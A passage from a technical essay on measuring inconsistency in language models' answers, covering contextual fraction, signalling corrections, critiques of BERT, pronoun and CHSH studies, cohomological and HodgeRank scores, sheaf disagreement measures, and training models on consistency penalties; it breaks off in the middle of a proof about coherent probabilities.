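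When the contexts are pairs that form a ring, as in both of these examples, we don't need the linear program. *Graph Approach to Extended Contextuality* (2019) explains that such data violate at most one of the basic inequalities, and that the violation is proportional to the contextual fraction. One quantum experiment in Abramsky and colleagues' paper has S = 2.5, so its fraction is 0.25. Quantum physics allows a fraction of at most about 0.41 in a CHSH test, so the strong circle, at 0.7, is further from a single distribution than any quantum CHSH experiment.

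The score also depends on how the tester combines questions. Suppose a model has a contextual fraction of 0.7 on each of two unrelated trios of questions. If each prompt asks about only one trio, the combined fraction is the larger of the two, which is 0.7. If every prompt contains a pair from each trio and the model answers the pairs independently, the combined fraction rises to 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.91, even though the model's behaviour on each trio is the same. Contextual fractions are therefore easiest to compare between models that answered the same questions in the same groupings.

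### Why signalling spoils the score

Everything so far assumes that how often a question gets each answer doesn't depend on which question is asked with it. When it does depend on this, the data show signalling, and the contextual fraction is positive even if there is no other inconsistency.

A single question is enough to show this. Suppose a model answers yes 60% of the time in one context and 40% in another. A single distribution can account for at most 40% yes answers and 40% no answers in both contexts, leaving 20% unaccounted for, so the contextual fraction is 0.2. This is just a violation of the law of one price, which we could find without computing the contextual fraction.

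*Corrected Bell and Noncontextuality Inequalities for Realistic Experiments* (Vallée, Emeriau and colleagues, 2023) points out that even physics experiments never produce data completely free of signalling, because samples are finite and equipment leaks a little information. The problem is more basic for language models. In physics, shielding or distance can separate Alice from Bob, but a model that receives two questions in one prompt processes both, and its first answer becomes part of the input for the second. The effects of order, format and irrelevant remarks described in earlier sections are all signalling or closely related to it.

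In the same setup, contextual answers can also have an ordinary cause. Suppose a model picks its first answer at random and then gives the opposite answer to the second question 90% of the time. It would produce the three tables for q = 0.9 with no signalling. Such a model really does fail to have one set of answers, but this doesn't require anything like quantum physics inside it.

### Two ways to allow for signalling

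One remedy keeps the contextual fraction but raises the bar. Vallée and colleagues define the signalling fraction as the smallest share of the data that we must set aside so that the rest shows no signalling. A similar linear program computes it, and *ConteXtuAlity* (2026), an open-source Python package, calculates both fractions. The data count as contextual only if

contextual fraction > 2 × number of contexts × signalling fraction.

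*Developments in Sheaf-Theoretic Models of Natural Language Ambiguities* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2024) explains the multiplier. Signalling could disturb each context separately, so its effects could add up across all of them, and the factor of 2 comes from how the proof measures distance between tables. Data that pass the bound are contextual, but because the bound allows for the worst case, data that fail it may be contextual too.

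The other remedy is Contextuality-by-Default, which Ehtibar Dzhafarov, Janne Kujala and others developed partly for psychology. It treats the same question in two contexts as two separate variables. If a model answers yes 60% of the time in one context and 40% in the other, the two variables can be equal at most 80% of the time. The method looks for one joint distribution that reproduces every table and makes each pair of variables for the same question equal as often as their yes rates allow. The data are contextual only if no such distribution exists. *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing* (2025) describes this as separating "direct influence" from contextuality.

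For yes/no questions asked in pairs around a ring, there is a simple formula. We code yes as +1 and no as −1, and take the average product of the two answers in each context. Then

excess = s − Δ − (n − 2),

where n is the number of questions and s is the largest total we can get by adding up the average products after reversing the sign of an odd number of them. Δ is the direct influence, the sum over all questions of the difference between a question's average answers in its two contexts. A positive excess means that the data are contextual. For the strong circle of three questions, each average product is −0.8, so s is 2.4 and the excess without signalling is 2.4 − 0 − 1 = 1.4.

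Now suppose the model also has a position bias, answering "yes" more often to the first question in a prompt and "no" more often to the second. We ask the pairs in the order 1–2, 2–3 and 3–1, so every question comes first once and second once. The answers in each pair still differ 90% of the time.

| Gap between a question's two yes rates | Contextual fraction | Needed to pass the corrected bound | Contextuality-by-Default excess |
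|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | more than 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | more than 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | more than 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | more than 1.8 | −0.4 |

The two methods disagree in the third row, where the corrected bound requires a fraction that no data could reach. Contextuality-by-Default still finds a conflict there, because the position bias is too small to explain how often the answers differ. For this bias, a simpler solution is to counterbalance the order of each pair, which removes the signalling.

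Chance differences in yes rates make the corrected bound even harder to pass. With 20 independent answers per pair and no real signalling, a question's yes rates in its two pairs differ by about 13 percentage points on average. The strong circle passes only if the signalling fraction is below about 0.12, so a tester would need hundreds of answers per pair.

Neither method identifies a faulty answer. In *Preface to Contextuality in Random Variables*, Dzhafarov, Kujala and Cervantes (2025) write that contextuality "can never be pinned to specific variables".

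### Fifty-two million sentences from BERT

*Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2024) reports the first large test on a language model. It used BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words, and short texts built from nouns and adjectives in the Simple English Wikipedia. One text says that there is an apple and a strawberry, then continues in one of three ways: one of them is red and the same one is round; one is round and the same one is sweet; or one is sweet and the other one is red. BERT estimated how likely each noun was to be the one described first.

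Of 51,966,480 such texts, 77,118 (0.15%) were contextual by the corrected bound and 36,938,948 (71%) by Contextuality-by-Default. The result mattered historically because earlier work had used small, hand-picked examples, but it provides very little evidence about whether BERT is consistent.

The template guarantees the conflict, because if the red one is round and the round one is sweet, then the sweet one can't be the other one. The researchers filled in the tables according to "same" and "other", so the contextual fraction is 1 for every text, and BERT's predictions affect only the amount of signalling.

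Under the corrected bound, a text is contextual if BERT gives both nouns a probability between about 42% and 58% in all three versions. The test therefore finds texts where BERT doesn't strongly favor either noun. Lo and colleagues found more of these texts when the nouns had similar meanings, as we would expect, since BERT then has less basis for favoring one over the other.

Contextuality-by-Default counts texts as contextual much more readily. If BERT chose "apple" with complete certainty in all three versions, the direct influence would be exactly 2, the threshold. With a probability of 99% in each version, it would be 1.96 and the text would count as contextual. Most of the texts lie close to this threshold, so a tiny amount of uncertainty is enough to change how they are classified. The figure of 71% is therefore compatible with a model that almost always gives the same answer.

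### A pronoun that should not matter

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with a more natural task. Each model had to choose between "he" and "she" for a person whose gender the text didn't reveal. In one item, a technician tells a customer that BLANK can pay in cash. An earlier sentence says that the technician told the customer "she had finished the repair" in some versions, and uses "he" in others. That pronoun refers to the technician, so it gives no information about the customer's gender.

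The pronoun in the earlier sentence still changed all five models' answers, and the models tended to repeat it. Unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" had smaller effects in most models. Without an earlier sentence, four models' choices correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role seems, but most of these correlations disappeared when the earlier sentence was included. A gender bias test that uses isolated sentences could therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in longer texts.

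It's less clear that the models took the pronoun to refer to a different person. When asked which of two people the blank referred to, they answered correctly between 45% of the time (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 74% of the time (Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B). A model that misreads the blank as referring to the technician is right to repeat the technician's pronoun, so some of the effect may come from poor reading comprehension.

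Kumar and colleagues then applied Contextuality-by-Default, in its version for two questions in two orders, to 180 pairs of templates in which the two people swap roles. Under the rule given in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), the answers are contextual if changing the order shifts the average product of the two answers by more than the sum of the changes in the two average answers. The pairs stayed contextual in 52% of cases for Phi-4, 39% for Gemma, 27% for GPT-OSS-20B, 22% for Llama 3.1 8B and 19% for Qwen. The researchers conclude that in these cases the dependence on context is irreducible and goes beyond simple repetition.

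The most serious reason to doubt these percentages is that the formula in the paper's appendix can't produce them. The rule requires the average product of the two answers, but the formula uses the product of their averages. Call the averages x and y in one order and x′ and y′ in the other. Because every average is between −1 and 1, xy and x′y′ can never differ by more than |x − x′| + |y − y′|, so the score could never be positive. The published results must come from a different calculation, which the paper doesn't describe.

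The paper also counts every score above zero as contextual and describes no allowance for random variation. In this experiment the researchers set the first pronoun, using "he" and "she" equally often, and the model chose only the second. Under the correct rule, a model that chose by coin flip would count as contextual in a third of the pairs. The study ran each pair with the options in both orders and counted it if either run was contextual, which raises the coin-flip figure to 56%. Real models are less random and should produce fewer false positives, but all five reported percentages are below 56%. In GPT-OSS-20B, the count also rose with temperature. Kumar and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory, but we would expect the same if many of the cases were noise.

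Even without noise, the correction removes only repetition that is equally strong in both directions. Suppose a model has no other bias and repeats the customer's pronoun for the technician 90% of the time, but repeats the technician's pronoun for the customer only 70% of the time. The average products are then 0.8 and 0.4, while the average answers don't change, so the pair counts as contextual.

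A model can also pass this kind of test automatically by always answering yes to both of two questions. *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing* (2026), which applies Contextuality-by-Default to paired business decisions, notes that such concentrated answers limit what an audit can show.

### CHSH scores above 2

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that language models violate the CHSH inequality. None of them corrected its scores for signalling.

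Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini for a good example of "The Animal Acts". Each prompt offered four answers, which matched each of two animals with each of two sounds. The animals were either horse and bear or tiger and cat, and the sounds were either growls and whinnies or snorts and meows. For each pair of animals and pair of sounds, the researchers asked for 81 answers with a prompt that encouraged imagination and 81 with a neutral one. ChatGPT scored 2.25 and 3.09, and Gemini scored 2.12 and 4. In an earlier experiment, 81 people had scored 2.42.

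The published frequencies show a lot of signalling. With the neutral prompt, ChatGPT chose the tiger 78% of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but only 4% of the time when they were snorts and meows, because cats meow. We can use the frequencies to apply Contextuality-by-Default, which requires the excess over 2 to be larger than the direct influence:

| Who answered | CHSH score | Excess over 2 | Direct influence |
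|---|---|---|---|
| 81 people | 2.42 | 0.42 | 3.78 |
| ChatGPT, imaginative prompt | 2.25 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| ChatGPT, neutral prompt | 3.09 | 1.09 | 4.50 |

None of the three comes close to being contextual. (The printed frequencies for the neutral prompt actually give a score of 3.53, probably because one entry is in the wrong column, but this doesn't change the verdict.)

Aerts and colleagues argue that the physicist's ban on signalling concerns locations in space, whereas they study how words combine into a meaning. They take a score above 2 to show that no single classical probability model fits the answers. That is true if "tiger or cat?" counts as the same question whichever sounds come with it. But the same is then true of any question whose answers depend on context, and we can detect that dependence without a CHSH test.

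In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025) gave models personas, such as a surgeon or a bus driver, and asked them to interpret sentences with two ambiguous words. Eight runs produced scores between 1.2 and 2.8. The highest and lowest scores came from runs of only five trials, and the largest run, with 200 trials, scored 1.83. The researchers acknowledge that signalling could explain scores above 2.

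The follow-up, *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 models under various sampling settings, mostly with ten trials each. It reports that 577 of 1,621 settings (35.6%) scored above 2, and that every model did so at least once. It concludes that fixed meanings inside a model can't fully explain how the model interprets language, and that safety filters that judge a text without its context can't be enough.

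These conclusions don't follow, because the design makes a genuine violation impossible. In every trial, four separate copies of a model answer under the four settings, so all four answers exist at once, whereas each trial of a real CHSH test produces only two of them. The proof that S can't exceed 2 therefore applies to every trial, whatever the answers are, and to the average. A score above 2 must come from the scoring formula or from missing answers. The scores also cluster around 2, and a model that chose the same meaning every time would score exactly 2.

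### When depending on context is correct

A contextual result doesn't always indicate a fault, even when the test is well controlled. *k-Contextuality as a Heuristic for Memory Separations in Learning* (2025) describes a translation task in which the same sentence appears in two passages and needs a different translation in each. The correct translations are contextual by construction, so a perfect translator would get a positive score. A model that always translated the sentence the same way would get at least one of the passages wrong.

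The same applies to most of the experiments above. "Bank" should mean something different in a sentence about rivers, and a cat is a better example than a tiger when one of the sounds is a meow. People's answers also depend on context in these ways. The pronoun study is a partial exception, since the technician's gender shouldn't affect the customer's, but even there neither "he" nor "she" is the correct answer.

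A positive score would be better evidence of inconsistent beliefs if the questions had fixed meanings and the answer to each couldn't depend on which others were asked with it. For example, a tester could ask a model whether three particular chemicals are toxic, two at a time and in both orders, with hundreds of runs per pair. If the model said in 90% of the runs for each pair that exactly one of the two was toxic, no single set of beliefs about the three chemicals could explain its answers. None of these studies ran such a test.

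## Cohomology and graded measures of failed fit

Computing the contextual fraction requires a weight for every complete assignment of answers, which is impractical for large sets of questions. Cohomology, a branch of algebra that studies when local data fit together into a whole, requires only the local data. It can prove that answers don't fit together. It doesn't measure how badly they fail to fit, but some related scores do.

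### Adding up differences around a loop

Suppose a surveyor reports that hill B is 5 metres higher than hill A, C is 3 metres higher than B, and A is 2 metres higher than C. Any two of these reports could be true together, but all three cannot. If the hills have heights a, b and c, the three differences must add up to (b − a) + (c − b) + (a − c) = 0, and the reported differences add up to 10. If the third report had put A 8 metres lower than C, the sum would be zero and heights of 0, 5 and 8 metres would fit all three reports.

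The first cohomology group, H¹, describes data on the links between points that no values at the points can explain. Two sets of link data represent the same element of H¹ if values at the points can explain their difference. For the three hills, an element of H¹ is the total around the loop.

The same reasoning applies to money. If a euro buys 1.10 dollars, a dollar buys 150 yen and a yen buys 0.0062 euros, then a euro traded around the loop becomes 1.023 euros. The logarithms of the three rates add up to more than zero, so no set of values for the currencies fits all three rates, and a trader can profit from them. Huntsman and colleagues use the Penrose triangle as their example. Each corner looks like a possible solid object, but the corners imply distances from the viewer that don't agree around the whole triangle.

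### Splitting preferences into a ranking and cycles

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, apply this idea to preferences with a method now known as HodgeRank. The points are the options, and each link carries a number Yᵢⱼ for how strongly the chooser prefers option i to option j. HodgeRank gives each option a score s and picks the scores that minimise

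sum over compared pairs of (Yᵢⱼ − (sᵢ − sⱼ))².

An ordinary least-squares fit gives each option a score. The differences between the scores are the ranking part of the preferences, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of squares of the original preference strengths, so we can state the cyclic part as a share of the total. This fit is much easier to compute than the smallest number of choices we would have to reverse to remove every cycle.

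One measure of strength is the log-odds, ln(P(i over j)/P(j over i)). In the three-option example, each option beats one rival and loses to the other by the same amount, so all three get the same score and the ranking part is zero. The cyclic share is therefore 100% at both values of q, but the squared size is 3 × (ln 9)² = 14.5 for q = 0.9 and 3 × (ln 1.5)² = 0.49 for q = 0.6.

| Choice probabilities: A over B, B over C, C over A | Sum around the loop | Cyclic share | Squared size of cyclic part |
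|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 (strong circle) | 6.59 | 100% | 14.5 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 (weak circle) | 1.22 | 100% | 0.49 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 (the other advisor) | 3.55 | 40% | 4.19 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 (one ranking, 10% mistakes) | 2.20 | 11% | 1.61 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.012 (Bradley–Terry model) | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The fourth row is a problem for reading the cyclic part as irrationality. The chooser in that row has one fixed ranking and makes a mistake on a tenth of all choices, yet gets a larger squared size than the weak circle. With log-odds, the HodgeRank score is zero only for choices that fit the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, a chooser who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must pick A over C almost 99% of the time. A score of zero is therefore a stricter requirement than weak stochastic transitivity or the mixture test, and a positive score may mean only that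 mistakes don't become rarer as options get further apart.

The share and the size should be reported together, because the share can be large even when the preferences are very weak overall. Coin flips produce a cyclic share of about a third on average. With 20 answers per pair, they also produce a squared size above 0.49 more than 10% of the time, so a tester would need more answers to be sure that the weak circle is not due to chance. Log-odds also become infinite when a model gives the same answer every time. Jiang and colleagues also allow strength to be measured as the difference between the two probabilities, which stays finite and gives squared sizes of 1.92 and 0.12 for the two circles.

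HodgeRank also helps find which choice doesn't fit. In the earlier example, a model follows the ranking A, B, C, D, E except that it picks E over A. If we count each choice as 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, the best-fitting scores are 0.4 for A and B, 0 for C, and −0.4 for D and E. The score differences are off by 1.8 for the choice between E and A, and by at most 1 for every other choice.

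Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic part further into a curl part and a harmonic part. The curl part has a non-zero sum around some triangle of compared options, and it accounts for all of the inconsistency in the three-option circle. The harmonic part sums to zero around every triangle but not around some longer loop. It can exist only where comparisons are missing, as in the earlier ring of four options. Strictly, only the harmonic part belongs to H¹ here, because the method treats every fully compared triangle as filled in, and loops filled by triangles don't count toward H¹.

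The split can suggest which comparisons in a ranking are reliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Their preferences would have a large curl and a small harmonic part, which suggests that a ranking is reliable for options that are far apart and unreliable for those close together. Counting circular triads doesn't make this distinction.

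### An obstruction for yes/no answers

We can't add answers such as yes and no around a loop as we can numbers, so the method for them needs an extra step. *On the Cohomology of Contextuality* (Carù, 2017) explains the version that Abramsky and colleagues developed. First we list the combinations of answers that occur in each context, ignoring how often each occurs. Then we choose one combination in one context and try to extend it by finding combinations in the other contexts that agree with it and with each other on every shared question.

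Specker's boxes are an example of failed fit. There are three yes-or-no questions, and the answers to any two always differ. If we answer yes to the first question and no to the second, the context with the second and third questions forces yes to the third. The context with the third and first questions then forces no to the first, which contradicts our original yes.

To turn this search into algebra, the method assigns each context a sum of combinations with whole-number weights, which may be negative. The cohomological obstruction is an element of H¹ that is zero exactly when some choice of these sums agrees on every shared question and includes the combination we started with. We can check this by solving linear equations with one unknown for each combination in each context, so the problem stays manageable even when there are too many complete assignments to list.

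An actual assignment is a special case of these sums, with a weight of 1 on a single combination in every context. If even the weighted sums can't agree, no assignment can contain the starting combination. A non-zero obstruction therefore proves a conflict. In Specker's boxes, each answer leaves only one possibility for the next, so allowing weights doesn't remove the conflict, and the obstruction is non-zero.

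An obstruction of zero does not prove that a model's choices are consistent, because the weights on rankings may be negative. For example, if a model always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no single ranking matches all three choices, but a weighted sum of rankings can. The rankings A, B, C and B, C, A each get a weight of 1, and B, A, C gets a weight of −1, for a total of 1. The two rankings that put B above A cancel, which leaves A over B with weight 1. B over C and C over A also have a total weight of 1 each, and their reverses have 0, so the weighted sum matches all three choices.

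Carù's counterexample shows that this can happen in a simple and symmetric set of contexts. Alice answers a₁ or a₂ and Bob answers b₁ or b₂, each with a number from 0 to 3. The possible answers follow four rules:

- b₁ equals a₁.
- b₁ equals a₂ or is one less.
- b₂ equals a₁ or is one less.
- b₂ is one more than a₂, except that b₂ is 0 when a₂ is 3.

Under the first three rules, b₂ must equal a₂ or be at most two below it. The fourth rule requires b₂ to be one above a₂ or three below it, so no assignment satisfies all four.

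The algebra misses this. Start with a₁ = 0 and b₁ = 0, then choose a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 1. The third rule doesn't allow a₁ = 0 together with b₂ = 1. But it does allow the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0) for a₁ and b₂, and we can add the first, subtract the second and add the third. For a₁ this gives 1 with weight 1 − 1 = 0 and 0 with weight 1. For b₂ it gives 1 with weight 1 and 0 with weight −1 + 1 = 0. The sum therefore looks exactly like a₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1. (The paper's displayed formula puts these three pairs in the wrong context, but its table of possible answers confirms this version.)

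A similar construction works from every starting point, so the obstruction is always zero even though no answer extends to a full assignment. This disproved a conjecture that the obstruction would detect every such total conflict if the contexts were symmetric and well connected. Carù also proved that higher cohomology groups do not help for data without signalling. The missed cases, which the paper calls "false positives", are false negatives for someone testing for inconsistency.

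The obstruction also doesn't distinguish strong conflicts from weak ones, so we need other measures to grade inconsistency. Whether the answers to each pair of yes/no questions differ 60% or 90% of the time, all four combinations occur, every assignment is possible, and the obstruction is zero. It becomes non-zero only when the answers always differ, so a single stray reply among thousands can make it zero, while the contextual fraction would barely change.

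### Two scores that measure disagreement

Both scores start from a sheaf, which attaches data to each context and specifies how data on overlapping contexts must match. *Toward a Spectral Theory of Cellular Sheaves* (Hansen and Ghrist, 2018) develops a version suited to calculation. Each point of a network holds a list of numbers, and each link has two restriction maps that make the data at its two ends comparable. Data that match on every link after these maps are applied form a global section, and the global sections make up the group H⁰.

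If the data don't match, we can add up the squared mismatches:

disagreement energy = sum over links of |F(data at one end) − F′(data at the other end)|²,

where F and F′ are the link's restriction maps. The sheaf Laplacian is the matrix L that gives this energy as xᵀLx when x lists all the data. The energy is zero for global sections and positive for everything else.

Robinson (2018), in *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces*, uses the largest mismatch instead. This score also needs data for the overlaps themselves, which we can get by asking each shared question alone:

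consistency radius = largest distance between a context's answer to a shared question and the answer to that question alone.

Suppose a model gives probabilities for rain, wind and cold tomorrow, in three contexts that each ask about two of them:

| Question | Asked with | Answer | Asked with | Answer | Asked alone | Squared mismatch between contexts | Largest distance from the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
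| Rain | wind | 0.7 | cold | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Wind | rain | 0.5 | cold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Cold | rain | 0.3 | wind | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The disagreement energy is 0.10, and 90% of it comes from rain. The consistency radius is 0.2. Robinson also calculates the radius for one part of the data at a time to find which context the inconsistency comes from. The radius is 0 for wind and cold, 0.1 for rain and wind, and 0.2 for cold and rain. The 0.4 for rain when the model is also asked about cold is therefore the answer that stands out. A tester can rank the parts of a large set of answers from most to least consistent by raising a threshold from zero and noting which contexts have a radius below it.

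Robinson proves that the distance from the answers to any global section is at least the radius divided by 1 + K, where K is the largest factor by which a restriction map can stretch distances. Here K is 1, because each map just picks out one answer, so at least one answer must change by 0.1 or more for them all to fit together. The actual minimum is 0.15, because 0.4 and 0.7 must become equal. Robinson also proves that the radius is continuous.

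These scores are meaningful only if the restriction maps are appropriate. *Sheaves as a Framework for Understanding and Interpreting Model Fit* (Kvinge, Joslyn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of six researchers who have published an average of 5.8 papers each. The two who belong to both of the group's collaborations average 7.5. If the maps require every subgroup to have the same average as the whole group, the difference of about 1.7 counts as a mismatch, even though nobody has made a mistake. Kvinge and colleagues want to find such differences because they use the score to see where a statistical model fits some groups worse than others. Someone testing a language model's beliefs would want a map only where the answers must agree.

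The scores can also miss a conflict. When Specker's boxes involve no signalling, there is no mismatch on any overlap, so both scores are zero. The scores also miss the conflict in the three-option example, because no comparison appears in more than one context.

We can repair this by adding a context that covers all the options together. For three options, it holds a probability for each of the six rankings. For each of the comparisons A above B, B above C, and C above A, a restriction map adds up the probabilities of the rankings that agree with it. We have no data for this context, so we choose the probabilities that minimize its disagreement with the other contexts. For the strong circle, the largest mismatch can be made as small as 0.233, which is the arbitrage profit. The minimum energy is 3 × 0.233² = 0.163, which is the squared-error incoherence score. Both minimums are zero for the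 weak circle.

This works only if the six probabilities can't be negative. If we allow any numbers that add up to 1, as plain linear algebra does, the energy is zero for both circles and even for a perfect one. The cohomological obstruction misses conflicts for the same reason. Ruling out negative values requires a linear program or something similar, with an unknown for every ranking or assignment, so the graded scores still require as much computation as a full check.

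### Paraphrases inside a model

The largest application to language models concerns activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. In *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, Grant and Wang (2026) linked pairs of sentences that mean the same thing and measured how their activations differ. They then looked for activation patterns that hardly change between paraphrases, which they call H⁰, and patterns that change the most, which they call the H¹ directions. This follows the usual reading of a sheaf Laplacian, in which small eigenvalues correspond to agreement and large ones to disagreement (*Polynomial Neural Sheaf Diffusion*, 2025).

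The H¹ directions are not strictly a cohomology group. Each sentence is linked only to its own paraphrase, so the network has no loops and its H¹ is zero. Grant and Wang acknowledge this and call the name a mnemonic for high disagreement. They also prove that the method amounts to calculating the covariance of the differences within pairs, a standard statistical calculation. In the abstract of their earlier workshop version, they present both sets of directions as a result of "sheaf cohomology" without this warning.

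The directions can be useful whatever we call them. Grant and Wang tested whether the activations for a new paraphrase of a fact could be used to pick out that fact from others of the same kind. Using only the 20 most stable directions raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models, and from 43% to 85% in GPT-2. LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from activations, was only as accurate as the unprocessed activations in all eight models, although Grant and Wang present their result as a win over it. Two methods that used labels for the facts did better than the 20 directions in five of the eight models.

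Zeroing the numbers that vary most between paraphrases changed the models' outputs 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as zeroing a control set. The control sets contained only 13% to 53% as much total variation, which explains part of this difference.

Real loops appear when Grant and Wang compare several layers of a model, the successive stages of its computation. Two paraphrases in two neighbouring layers form a square, which tests whether moving to the next layer affects both sentences alike. They measured the harmonic mass, the share of the differences that belongs to such loops. With two layers, it ranged from 0.0001 in Mistral-7B to 0.079 in Llama-2-7B, whereas random data would average 0.25. This is cohomology in the strict sense, but it depends on leaving the squares empty. If we fill them with triangles, the loops no longer count and the harmonic mass is zero by construction.

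Across six models, those with a higher harmonic mass tended to be more fragile (rank correlation 0.90), though this is a very small sample. After a random perturbation to their activations, Mistral-7B still produced the right fact 39.4% of the time and Llama-2-7B only 4.2%.

Other attempts to use loops failed. Grant and Wang built a network with 66 independent loops by putting the paraphrases of each fact in a ring and linking facts of the same type. Disagreement around these loops was no different from disagreement in a network with shuffled paraphrases. Constraining all the paraphrases of a fact together improved retrieval by 6.5 points, but a chain without a loop worked about as well as a ring.

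### Claims and step-by-step answers

In 2024, Huntsman and colleagues proposed something closer to a test of beliefs. They asked versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT to rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10, with 100 runs per pair. They also outlined how sheaves might combine such ratings across laws or social media posts, but did not build this.

Their flat-earth example also shows a difficulty with the first part. ChatGPT sometimes gave a lower rating to the pair of claims that flat planets have red skies and that the earth is flat, and the researchers take this as a way to detect the conflict with a blue sky. But these two claims are consistent with each other. An accurate judge would give all three pairs a 10, so the ratings would not show the conflict. A sheaf could reveal it only if its data included what each claim implies about the colour of the sky.

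Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, compare two routes to the same answer. They ask a model a question directly, such as who was President when World War 2 ended. They also ask it when the war ended, then ask who was President at the time the model gave. The two final answers should agree. The name comes from operads, an algebra of operations that plug into one another. Bottman and Richardson (2026) develop the theory in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*. The method shares with cohomology the idea that the result shouldn't depend on the route, but it doesn't use cohomology.

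The study tested twelve models on four sets of questions that require two steps. Models whose two answers agreed more often were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. A model's rate of agreement predicted its accuracy with an average error of 3.0 percentage points, without using any correct answers. The average error was 4.6 points when the prediction used agreement among ten sampled chains of reasoning instead.

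We should expect a strong correlation, because two correct answers always agree and two wrong ones often don't. Agreement also helped predict which individual answers were right, even after the researchers accounted for how much repeated answers varied. Their comparison of compute favors the combined score, which uses six calls to the model against three. They describe the comparison as equal because the new check and three sampled answers each take three calls, but the combined score needs both.

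For five models that reason before answering, Bottman and colleagues took the two steps from the model's own reasoning. In these models, the sampled answers alone were the better predictor, and combining both predictors worked best.

Splitting a question can lose information that the direct route keeps, so the routes can disagree even when the model has made no mistake. If the model answers that the war ended in 1945, the second question has two correct answers, because Roosevelt died in April of that year and Truman took over.

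None of these studies applied a cohomological obstruction, a disagreement energy or a consistency radius to a model's stated probabilities or preferences. Grant and Wang studied activations, and write that they have not tried logically equivalent statements. Bottman and colleagues used questions with known answers, and none of their question sets tests values. The mathematics is well developed, but there is almost no evidence about what applying it to a model's beliefs or values would show.

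HodgeRank would be the easiest method to start with because the data already exist. Mazeika and colleagues compared only a fraction of the possible pairs of outcomes, so their results could contain long cycles that counting triads would not reveal. HodgeRank's least-squares fit to the same answers would show how much of each model's preferences is a ranking, how much is circular among triples, and how much is circular only over longer loops.

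## Training a model to lower its inconsistency score

An inconsistency score is attractive as a training signal because computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so getting more training data only takes more questions. In the most detailed experiments so far, however, training on the score worked reliably only when it also compared some of the model's answers with the correct ones.

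### From a score to a penalty

Ordinary training scores each answer separately. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that it therefore can't express a requirement that involves two or more answers, such as giving the same answer however a question is worded. They propose a consistency function, which takes a group of questions and answers and returns a higher value when the answers fit together.

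They describe three ways to use it. A hard constraint considers only versions of the model that meet the requirement. A soft penalty subtracts something from the training objective for each violation. Posterior regularisation finds the nearest distribution of answers that meets the requirement and pulls the model towards it. (Their printed formula for this adds the distance where it should subtract it.)

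With a betting loss, the soft penalty looks like this:

training loss = error on ordinary tasks + λ × the bettor's guaranteed profit.

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to consistency. If a model assigns probability 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, the profit is (0.7 + 0.5 − 1)/2 = 0.1, and training lowers the loss by reducing either probability. This works because the profit changes smoothly with the probabilities.

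Developers can't differentiate through sampled text, so they use reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that is highest when repeated attempts at a question all reach the same final answer, even if that answer is wrong.

A penalty on inconsistency doesn't determine which consistent answers the model ends up with. In the strong circle, where q = 0.9, the profit falls equally fast whichever of the three probabilities we lower. If we lower all three together, the score reaches zero when each is 2/3. The penalty then stops changing the model, although the model still chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A most of the time. Choosing at random within each pair would also remove the penalty, as would reversing one of the three preferences to get a ranking.

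### Why the nearest coherent answers are more accurate

As in the earlier example of the runners, moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones lowers the penalty whatever happens. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove this in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, and also show that no other list of probabilities can have a lower penalty than a coherent list in every outcome. In their example, a forecaster gives event E a probability of 0.95 and event F only 0.55, although F happens whenever E does. The nearest coherent probabilities, by straight-line distance, are 0.75 for both.

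| What happens | Squared error of 0.95 and 0.55 | Of 0.75 and 0.75 | Of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both E and F | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Only F | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.5 |

The correction to 0.75 lowers the error in every row by at least 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, the squared distance between the two lists.

To see why, treat each list as a point f in space. Each outcome is also a point, w, with 1 for every event that happens and 0 for the rest, so the squared error is the squared distance from f to w. The coherent set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let g be its nearest point to f. The angle at g between f and w must be at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step from g towards w would stay inside the set and come closer to f. It follows that

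|g − w|² ≤ |f − w|² − |f − g|².

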